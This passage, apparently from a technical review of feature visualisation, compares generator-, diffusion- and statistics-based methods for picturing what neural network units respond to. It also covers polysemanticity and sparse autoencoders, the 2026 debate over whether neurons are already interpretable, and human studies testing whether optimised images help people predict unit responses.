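Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped adjusting the image directly. They adjusted the input of a second network, a generator G, which draws an image from a list of 4,096 numbers called a code. The search is for

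z* = argmax [ f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ],

where z is the code. At each step, G draws an image, the network under study computes the unit's activation, and backpropagation carries the gradient through both networks back to z. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can therefore reach only images that G can draw.

G had learned to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations it produces in CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. G was trained to match the photograph's pixels and its features inside CaffeNet, and to produce images that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones. During the search, Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

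The resulting class pictures have natural colours and often show one centred object, such as a table lamp, but their layout depends at least partly on the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators that start from the codes of convolutional layers, the pictures for the same classifier showed repeated fragments instead. They had taken the centred objects as evidence that the classifier had learned whole objects, contrary to what the 2015 study had inferred from its repetitive fooling images, but the effect of the generator weakens this conclusion.

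One suggested reason for the difference is that a number in a fully connected layer can represent how many robins there are or where they sit, whereas a convolutional code describes each patch separately, so the search has to coordinate the patches.

### A pull towards likely images

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, derived a more general update from Bayes' rule. For a chosen class y,

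p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y).

Here p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images, and p(y|x) is the classifier's confidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since p(y) is the same for every image, it disappears from the gradient:

∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x).

Climbing this gradient, with some random noise added at each step, gives the update

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(y|x) + noise.

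The ε₁ term moves the image towards a natural image of any class. The ε₂ term raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen class, and the noise helps the search find varied images. If ε₁ and the noise are set to zero, the search only raises the classifier's confidence, which can produce a fooling image.

The program can't calculate p(x) for photographs, but it needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from images, supplies an estimate. If R(x) is its cleaned-up version of x, and the noise in its training had variance σ², then

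∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ².

The direction from an image to its cleaned-up version is thus the direction in which images become more probable. Suppose an image is a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The true gradient of log p(x) at x = 2 is −2. With noise variance σ² = 0.01, the best possible denoiser returns 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Dividing the change from 2 by σ², as in the formula, gives about −1.98.

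This worked poorly on pixels, so Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the generator's code, which made the images more varied. ε₁ and ε₂ are equal in the derivation, but their best version used 0.00001 for ε₁ and 1 for ε₂. A large ε₁ made the images generic.

Even with this prior, the search still produced some fooling images when it targeted a particular sentence from an image-captioning network. These images were unrecognisable but scored highly for the sentence. Other searches failed on "people" and "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training set. A poor picture may therefore be due to the generator's limits rather than a gap in what the network has learned.

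### Diffusion models in the same role

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. *DiG-IN* (2023) searches for a starting noise pattern and a conditioning input (numbers that steer the model) that produce an image with a high activation. The gradient must pass back through all the denoising steps. Storing every step's intermediate results takes too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed.

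*DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt instead, and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn it into an image. This suits a class such as "tiger", but many inner units respond to things that are hard to put into words. For one such feature, Zhou and colleagues got an activation of 1.4 with *DEXTER*, while other methods reached about 15. This is only one feature, but it illustrates how a search can produce a plausible image that barely activates its target.

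### Matching the network's stored statistics

Another method uses real images indirectly, by requiring the generated image to produce realistic activity inside the network. *Dreaming to Distill* (2019) does this with a technique called DeepInversion. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance of each channel's activations from training. DeepInversion raises a class score while penalising differences between these stored values and the same statistics for the generated images. It needs no photographs because the network already contains the stored values.

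It works on batches of images, and batch size matters. Görgün and colleagues report that CLIP classified 29.9 per cent of the pictures correctly when the program made 64 at a time, but only 4.7 per cent when it made them one at a time. The stored statistics describe many photographs together, so no single picture should have to match them.

Mean and variance also leave out a lot. Suppose a channel has activations of (0, 4, 5) at three positions in one image and (1, 2, 6) in another. Both have a mean of 3 and the same variance, but the first image has two strong responses and the second has one.

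### Matching whole distributions with VITAL

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, matches the full sorted list of activations instead. For a class, it works as follows:

1. Pick 50 random training photographs of the class as references.
2. Run them through the network. For each channel in several layers, sort each photograph's activations by size, then average the sorted lists.
3. Start with a random image, run it through the network, and rank its activations in each channel.
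4. Set a target for each position. The strongest activation gets the largest value in the averaged list, the second strongest gets the second largest, and so on.
5. Change the pixels to reduce the squared differences between activations and targets, with small penalties on contrast and roughness. Return to step 3.

Suppose two reference photographs have activations of (0, 5, 1) and (7, 0, 1) in some channel. Sorting each set gives (0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 7), which average to (0, 1, 6). If the generated image has activations of (6, 5, 7), matching them to these averages by rank gives targets of (1, 0, 6). VITAL discourages repeated motifs in this way, by keeping one strong response and suppressing the other two. Sorting discards the location of each response, and Görgün and colleagues concede that VITAL has trouble with complicated spatial arrangements.

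For an inner unit, the references are the 50 patches of training photographs that activate it most, each from a different photograph. Matching these patches directly would copy everything they share, so if a unit detects birds' beaks and the patches also contain grass, the generated picture would contain grass too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit, dividing its activation among the earlier neurons that contributed to it. A channel that responds to grass but contributes nothing to the beak unit gets a score near zero.

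### VITAL's scores

Görgün and colleagues used ResNet50 to generate pictures of the ImageNet classes, then checked how often ResNet50 and CLIP gave the pictures the intended label. A lower FID is better.

| Images | ResNet50 | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

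The real photographs include only those the network classified correctly. For four other networks, CLIP recognised between 56 and 68 per cent of VITAL's pictures, far more than for any other method.

ResNet50's own score is a poor measure of the pictures' quality, because VITAL makes the pictures produce activations like those of photographs that the network has learned to label. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to the references, ResNet50 still labelled 99.9 per cent of the pictures as intended, but the share that CLIP labelled as intended fell to 47.3 per cent. CLIP provides a more independent check of whether a picture looks like a tiger, for example, but it does not measure whether the classifier uses what the picture shows.

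VITAL's objective for a class contains no term that raises the class's logit, and the class affects the picture only through the choice of photographs. The results in the table come from the version without relevance scores. When Görgün and colleagues added those scores for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and its colour and lost other parts, such as the stem. They describe this as a trade-off, in which the picture without the scores is easier for people to understand and the one with them is more faithful to the network's reasoning.

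A more direct test on 90 inner neurons in ResNet50 compared the activations from generated pictures with those from each neuron's 50 most exciting real images. A score of 0.5 means the generated pictures excite the neurons about as strongly as the real ones. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's pictures therefore excite their neurons strongly, but copies of the reference patches would too.

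### Staying as close as possible to real images

Zhou and colleagues look for a whole distribution of images rather than a single best one. In their formulation, p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature. They look for the distribution q that stays closest to p while its average activation reaches a chosen level m:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to the average of s(x) under q being at least m.

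KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where a higher target m requires a larger β. This has the same form as the Bayesian rule above, with exp(βs(x)) in place of the classifier's confidence, so the gradient of log q(x) is again a pull towards natural images plus a pull towards higher activation.

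An invented example with four kinds of image shows how β changes the result.

| Image | Activation | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photograph | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | <0.01% |
| Weak example | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | <0.01% |
| Clear example | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 0.01% |
| Fooling noise | 20 | 10⁻¹⁰% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With moderate guidance, clear examples become common and noise stays rare. With strong guidance, most results are noise, because its activation outweighs its tiny probability. If the prior gave the noise a probability of exactly zero, it would never appear, even though the unit responds to it more strongly than to anything else.

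To draw images from q, Zhou and colleagues use a method they call EnergyDPS, which steers a diffusion model trained on ImageNet:

1. Start with pure noise.
2. Ask the diffusion model to predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Use this prediction to take an ordinary denoising step.
4. Run the predicted image through the network under study, and find the gradient of s with respect to the noisy image.
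5. Add a small multiple of that gradient, and return to step 2 until no noise remains.

Exact sampling would need a correction that nobody can compute for real images, so the program uses the gradient in step 4 instead. It also switches the guidance off whenever the activation passes a set limit.

They tested EnergyDPS on 100 random features of DINOv3, a vision network that learns without labels. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt much as *DEXTER* does, and tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Raters saw four pictures at a time, without knowing the method, and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures shared a concept. Averaged over the four human raters, EnergyDPS scored 2.9, MACO 2.0 and DiffExplainer 1.8. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model also preferred EnergyDPS. The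 human raters' scores varied widely, and one rater gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture, twice as long as MACO. The ratings show that its pictures are easier to describe, but nobody knew the correct descriptions, so a picture of a clear but wrong concept would have scored just as well.

### Does the content come from the unit or the prior?

Görgün and colleagues object to generative models because it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the generator and which from the network under study. The same objection applies to the reference photographs used by their own method, VITAL. They report that VITAL also works with references from the test set, and that CLIP recognised 61.6 per cent of the pictures made this way. This shows that the network need not have seen the references in training, but the pictures may still contain things that don't matter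 to the unit. In a preliminary test, the pictures lost their coherence when the references were chosen at random, regardless of class.

The best evidence for a learned prior comes from Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 work on the generator. They trained three networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator drew cut-up objects, wrong colours or blurred details for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the ordinary ones. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues still warn that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading pictures, but they cite this result as a surprising sign of the generator's flexibility.

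The experiment shows that the generator doesn't make every picture look natural. But each network had to distinguish whole objects from cut-up ones, or normal colours from swapped ones, so these properties necessarily affected its outputs. An ordinary classifier's activation may be about the same for a whole pepper as for a cut-up one, in which case the generator can supply the whole pepper by default.

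An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that very different images can activate a feature about equally. They made EnergyDPS also steer the image towards a caption describing a great white shark. As the match with the caption improved, the content of the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They use this to argue against adding outside goals to the search. A prior is also an outside influence, and it could determine content in the same way wherever that content has little effect on the unit's activation.

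Zhou and colleagues accept that their pictures depend on the prior. They defend natural images as a reference because people can inspect them and the network was trained on them, but concede that such a prior may miss unnatural patterns that are important in the network. They also found that samples moved further from the diffusion model's unguided output as the activation rose, so the method isn't just reproducing its prior. When they switched to a diffusion model trained only on faces, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They could have learned more about the source of the content by also checking which features appeared under both priors.

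A stronger control would compare two networks trained to differ in a known way. Researchers could train one on photographs in which only horses stand on grass, and the other on photographs in which every class appears on grass equally often. They would then visualise the "horse" class in both networks, using the same generator or the same reference photographs. Grass would help only the first network recognise horses. If it were equally prominent in both images, it would probably have come from the prior.

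To test whether a unit responds to an object in a generated image, a researcher can erase the object and measure the activation again. If erasing a baseball barely changes the activation, the activation didn't depend on the baseball. The 2019 survey describes a similar check on a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues had searched for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the resulting images showed branches without birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The generator had no part in making that photograph, so the error must come from the captioning network.

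## Does one picture show everything a unit responds to?

Searching for the image that activates a unit most produces one image, even when the unit responds to several different things. Suppose a unit's activation can reach 10 for a cat's face and 9.5 for the front of a car. The best image shows a cat, and nothing in it suggests that the unit also responds to cars, even if the noise is removed.

In *Feature Visualization*, for example, the ordinary optimised picture for channel 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, shows a pair of eyes and edges that all curve downwards. This suggests that the channel detects the top of a dog's head. But when Olah and colleagues made a set of deliberately different pictures for it, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They concluded that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activate it are broadly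 consistent with this, and one shows a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

### Starting from different groups of photographs

Starting the search from different images can produce different pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues used this to get peppers of several colours from one class output. Their 2016 multifaceted method runs a class's training photographs through the network and groups those that produce similar activations in a late layer. Each search then starts from an average of similar photographs in one group. The average is a blur with the group's typical colours and layout, so searches for different groups start near different kinds of example. Wei and colleagues had also grouped activations, but they used the centre of each group as a target for the search to match.

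*Feature Visualization* describes the success of the 2016 method as limited, possibly because the searches differ only in their starting images, so two searches can still reach the same maximum. The method also can't start from a kind of image missing from the collection. Nguyen and colleagues later produced more varied images by searching through an image generator, although a generator can add content of its own.

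### Optimising several images together

Olah and colleagues optimise several images at once and add a penalty for similarity between them. They measure similarity by comparing which channels respond together in each image. This idea comes from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one image in the style of another. Comparing pixels would work poorly, because an image would count as new if a dog's head in it moved slightly to the left.

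For each image, the program computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = the sum, over all positions, of (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j).

An entry is large if the two channels respond strongly at the same places. The program then treats each table as one long list of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between the lists for every two images. For n images, it maximises

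f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) − λ × (the sum of cos(Gₐ, G_b) over all pairs of different images),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The following invented examples use a layer with only two channels, one for eyes and one for fur, and two positions.

| First image | Second image | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| An eye on the left | An eye on the right | 1 |
| An eye and fur in the same place | An eye and fur in different places | 0.71 |
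| Only an eye | Only fur | 0 |

Moving a motif doesn't reduce the penalty, because G sums over all positions. The images have to differ in what they contain or in how the parts combine. The penalty produced four different curved patterns for channel 97 in mixed4a, and several types of ball for channel 9 in mixed5a, a later layer.

However, any difference between the images lowers the penalty, even one that has nothing to do with the unit. If adding an eye to one image barely lowers the activation, the search may add it just to make that image less like the others. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details such as eyes appear.

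The images can also differ in unnatural ways. For example, the ball pictures didn't divide neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Grouping real photographs can separate such types more naturally, but it may reveal less about how the network would respond to other kinds of image.

### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

Some units respond to things that seem unrelated, and researchers call these units polysemantic. The different pictures for unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, show cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong things to visualise.

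The alternative is to visualise a combination of neurons. Let a(x) be the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer, and let v be a list of weights of the same length. The search then maximises

v·a(x),

the weighted sum of the activations. In a convolutional layer, the program can compute this at every position and add up the results. Each v is a direction in activation space, the space of all possible combinations of activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

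Suppose two neurons both respond to a cat and a car, with activations of (2, 1) for the cat and (1, 2) for the car. The direction (2, −1) gives 3 for the cat and 0 for the car, and (−1, 2) gives the reverse. Visualising these two directions could separate the cat from the car, which the pictures of the individual neurons mix together.

Finding such directions is the hard part. According to *Feature Visualization*, Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau and colleagues found that neurons were interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They chose their published examples by hand, so we can't use those pictures to estimate how often random directions are interpretable. Neurons should have some advantage in a network like GoogLeNet, because ReLU acts on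 each neuron separately and so treats the neurons' directions differently from all others.

Adding directions sometimes gives a sensible result. When Olah and colleagues combined a neuron for black-and-white images with one for mosaics, the search produced a black-and-white mosaic. But they wrote in 2017 that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether any were especially meaningful.

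### Learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder learns the directions from data. The reason for using one is a hypothesis called superposition, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activations a into a list of feature values z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild a from z. Training minimises

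‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …),

where â is the rebuilt list. The second term favours descriptions that use few features. In the example above, describing the cat by its two neurons takes the values 2 and 1, which add up to 3. A feature that points exactly in the cat's direction, with a length of 1, needs only the value 2.24.

*SALVE* trains such an autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the output of ResNet-18, a convolutional network fine-tuned to recognise ten classes. To picture a feature, the program runs an image through the network and then the encoder, and adjusts the pixels using the gradient of the feature's value. It applies the usual penalties on contrast and total variation, along with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. The encoder has no non-linear step, so each feature's value is v·a(x) plus a constant, and the search is the same as for any other direction.

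Most of the strong features corresponded to a single class, as expected so close to the output of a ten-class network. One exception, a "tower" feature, responded to both churches and tall petrol pumps. When *SALVE* reduced the weights connected to this feature, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, perhaps because the network could also use other cues for churches, such as stained glass. Someone who saw only the class names might have called the feature polysemantic, but the photographs that activate it share an obvious shape.

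Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet itself. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied the early layers and visualised the features with dataset examples and optimised images. Some of the features were curve detectors missing from the set known from single neurons. Gorton also reports that the method split some polysemantic neurons into features with a more consistent meaning. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes separate features for animals facing left and right, which both feed into a feature for animal faces in the next layer.

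But a readable feature isn't necessarily something the network learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. *SALVE* found that the features can also vary between training runs of the autoencoder, although editing the network with them had consistent effects.

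### Did researchers misread the cat-and-car neuron?

Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron in arguing that neurons are not natural units for people to study. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the neuron. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition.

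Under the new interpretation, the neuron detects V shapes. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news article about the essay, the neuron responds to the pointed face of a fox, the front of a car, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, have the opposite effect. Cammarata blames the earlier mistake partly on the search, because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the strongest images include whiskers and fur even if the neuron mainly responds to the shape.

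The flames and the spray are the best evidence for this, because they are neither animals nor cars. The new optimised pictures are weaker evidence, because Cammarata's team adjusted the regularisers so that the search would follow how real images activate the neuron. A more direct test would be to show the network V shapes made of many other materials, along with round-faced cats.

The round shapes come from the neuron's negative pole. A neuron's weighted sum can be negative before ReLU, and a search can look for the image that minimises it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) questions what such an image can tell us, because ReLU keeps positive values but sets negative ones to 0. Sums of −1 and −50 give the next layer the same input. In GoogLeNet, the negative picture can therefore help identify what suppresses a neuron, but it doesn't show a second signal that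 the neuron sends.

Cammarata also rejects another standard example from GoogLeNet, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers had thought the network was storing the car there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata found no later neuron that uses this combination. According to Leiphone, the new explanation is that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.

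The broadest evidence comes from retraining networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons with broader meanings, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. Leiphone describes a more extreme test in which the team cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. One of the ten responded to curves and rings at angles that had previously needed ten separate detectors.

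These results count against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts. But the 99 per cent figure is for an improved network, so they don't show that the original GoogLeNet is free of such mixing. Retraining the original design still produced messy deep layers, which Cammarata attributes to neurons gradually coming to respond to related concepts. Leiphone reports that sparse autoencoder features responded to a range several times as broad as that of neurons, which is hard to reconcile with Gorton's finding that these features split mixed neurons into cleaner parts.

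### Evidence from language models

Most of the other evidence from late 2026 concerns language models. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of poles had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs. A neuron still counts as clean by this method even if its two poles have unrelated jobs, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included. Separating the poles makes more sense here than in GoogLeNet, because neurons in many language models can pass on strongly negative values.

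Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a language model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it added the name "John" in both cases. Activation maximisation shows only what excites a unit, so it would miss this kind of connection. The 1 per cent figure doesn't rule out a neuron that does unrelated things on different occasions.

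Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay. They found that most neurons in one language model had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were genuinely polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each of those neurons could still have a clear meaning, but a full explanation would have to cover far more of them.

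Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several sceptical reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

The two sides may also be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and vision transformers have one too. If the argument holds for vision transformers, single neurons would be good targets for visualisation inside their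 layers, while the stream between the layers would need learned directions.

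## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit does?

An optimised picture can look clear and still mislead people about what a unit responds to. A better test than looking at the picture, which is mainly how researchers judged them for about a decade, is whether someone who has seen it can predict how the unit will respond to a new image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first such test on units inside a network rather than on its final decisions.

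### Choosing between two photographs

The study used channels in GoogLeNet and pictures made with the 2017 recipe. In each trial, a participant saw up to nine reference images that strongly activated a channel, usually alongside others that activated it as little as possible. The references were either all optimised or all real photographs. Two new photographs appeared between the references, one from each end of the channel's range of activations. The participant had to choose the one that activated the channel strongly, and was then told whether the answer was right. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

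Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Reference images | Optimised | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 65% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images scored close to chance, so the optimised pictures helped. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. On trials they got right, people answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with optimised pictures, and were more often very confident.

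People who knew feature visualisation, or at least convolutional networks, did about as well as people who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, though a study of 23 people could easily miss a small effect. Olah and colleagues had chosen some channels for their appendix because they were easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on random channels, and the difference wasn't significant, so the published pictures don't seem to be unusually helpful.

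Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimised pictures were, and a few found them exhausting. The easy channels tended to have reference images with clear shapes or parts of objects. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't explain how the participants had done it.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

One objection is that this task unfairly favours photographs, because they are easier to compare with other photographs than optimised pictures are. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to real images. That is a reasonable defence of the test as a measure of usefulness, but a weaker one if the aim is to check whether optimised pictures separate causes from things that merely occur with them.

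For the channel that responds to stripes but whose dataset examples show baseballs, the strongly activating test photograph probably shows a baseball too, because it is also chosen from the most strongly activating images in a similar collection. A participant who has wrongly concluded that the channel detects baseballs will choose that photograph and be marked right, whereas one who has seen an optimised picture of stripes has to notice the stitching on the ball. People can therefore do well at the task by knowing what usually accompanies a feature, as well as by knowing the feature itself.

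People can also find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the test photographs does too, the other must be right. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 for the unit. These should reveal almost nothing about what the unit prefers, but people still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

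Elimination makes scores on the original task overstate people's understanding, by different amounts for different networks. With ordinary references, people had scored 83 per cent on the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on the transformer, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline. Elimination can't explain why photographs helped people more than optimised pictures, because photographs also helped more when Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference and no weak ones.

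### Nine networks and a slightly harder choice

GoogLeNet might have been a special case, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same kind of test on nine networks. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. People shown photographs as references were right about 80 per cent of the time on every network. Optimised pictures helped less in every comparison.

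One of the networks was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes even plain activation maximisation produce recognisable pictures. Optimised pictures helped people significantly more on this network than on an ordinary ResNet-50. Photographs still helped far more, so noise in the optimised pictures can't be the only reason they do worse.

Optimised pictures also tended to be less helpful on more accurate networks. The method may explain this as much as the networks do, since researchers had developed it mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the penalty for similar pictures to suit each network, but couldn't retune everything. There was no generally accepted method for vision transformers, and the team decided against the one available because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

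At first, the test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers then replaced the most activating photograph with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still a very strong response. People's scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were optimised pictures.

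It would be unfair to expect people to predict these responses if the unit responded to one thing at its strongest and to something else slightly below that. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which would suggest such a split, and found that it tapered off smoothly. A unit could still respond to both cats and cars over the same range of activations. But the result suggests that people had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme images without learning much about its ordinary behaviour. An optimised picture is even further outside that ordinary range than the strongest photograph.

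### Covering part of a photograph

A test of the causal claim has to separate features that normally occur together. In an earlier study, from 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues did this by covering part of a photograph. If people know which feature makes a unit respond, they should be able to predict how the response changes when that feature is covered.

The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and covered part of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They made two versions of each photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both versions and chose the one they thought activated the channel more. For a channel that responds to a dog's eye, the right choice would be the version with the eye visible.

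The study recruited 323 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, five groups of 50 saw different references:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised pictures | 68% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised pictures | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but the optimised pictures had no significant advantage over the others. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

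This is better evidence about causes than the choice between two photographs, because both versions show the same dog, so knowing that a channel responds to dogs isn't enough to choose correctly. However, the square has a fixed size, and one that hides an eye may also hide most of the dog's face. Someone who thinks the channel detects faces will then choose the same version as someone who correctly thinks it detects eyes.

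The task also leaves little room for any reference images to improve people's scores. Someone who knows nothing about the channel and always picks the version that hides less of the main object would score about 63 per cent. The blurred photographs show almost directly which part matters, yet they helped no more than ordinary ones. Either people couldn't use this information or the task was too hard for better information to make much difference. Some channels, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than others. People also did better when the two covered versions differed more in activation.

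The study found no evidence that optimised pictures help people understand causes better than photographs do. It can't rule out an advantage on a finer test, such as one that covers only the eye.

### Newer pictures on the same task

All these studies used variants of the 2017 method, so better pictures might give better results. Fel and colleagues tested their own method, MACO, which holds the strength of every wave in the image constant, on a version of the covering task. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The remaining 174 saw MACO pictures with or without transparency, pictures from the 2017 method, or no pictures. Each person answered 57 questions about 19 classes in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

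Both kinds of MACO picture helped significantly more than the 2017 pictures or no pictures. The 2017 pictures did not differ significantly from no pictures, but their estimated effect was similar to that in the 2021 study, which had found that they helped. Fel and colleagues report differences in log-odds (the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Their figures imply that the 2017 pictures raised the log-odds by 0.26, MACO with transparency by 0.69, and MACO without transparency by 0.92. For a person who would score 60 per cent with no pictures, these effects would mean scores of about 66, 75 and 79 per cent. In the 2021 study, the 2017 method had raised accuracy from 60 to 68 per cent.

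The advantage for MACO looks real, but the experiment tested only class outputs. If people recognise a peacock in the picture, they can choose the version of the photograph in which more of the peacock is visible. The word "peacock" might have helped them just as much, and researchers already know the name of every class. Pictures would be most useful for inner units, which have no names. The experiment also had no group that saw real photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO's pictures help people as much as photographs do.

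The position of the square mattered a great deal. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues followed the 2021 rule and put one of the two squares where it left the activation highest. That square was often on the background, and people who saw no pictures were right 83 per cent of the time. In the main study, they moved it onto another object or another part of the same object.

That pilot makes a later result from Görgün and colleagues hard to interpret. They tested VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real images, by giving 42 people a covering task on four class outputs and nine inner neurons of ResNet50.

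| Pictures | Classes | Inner neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

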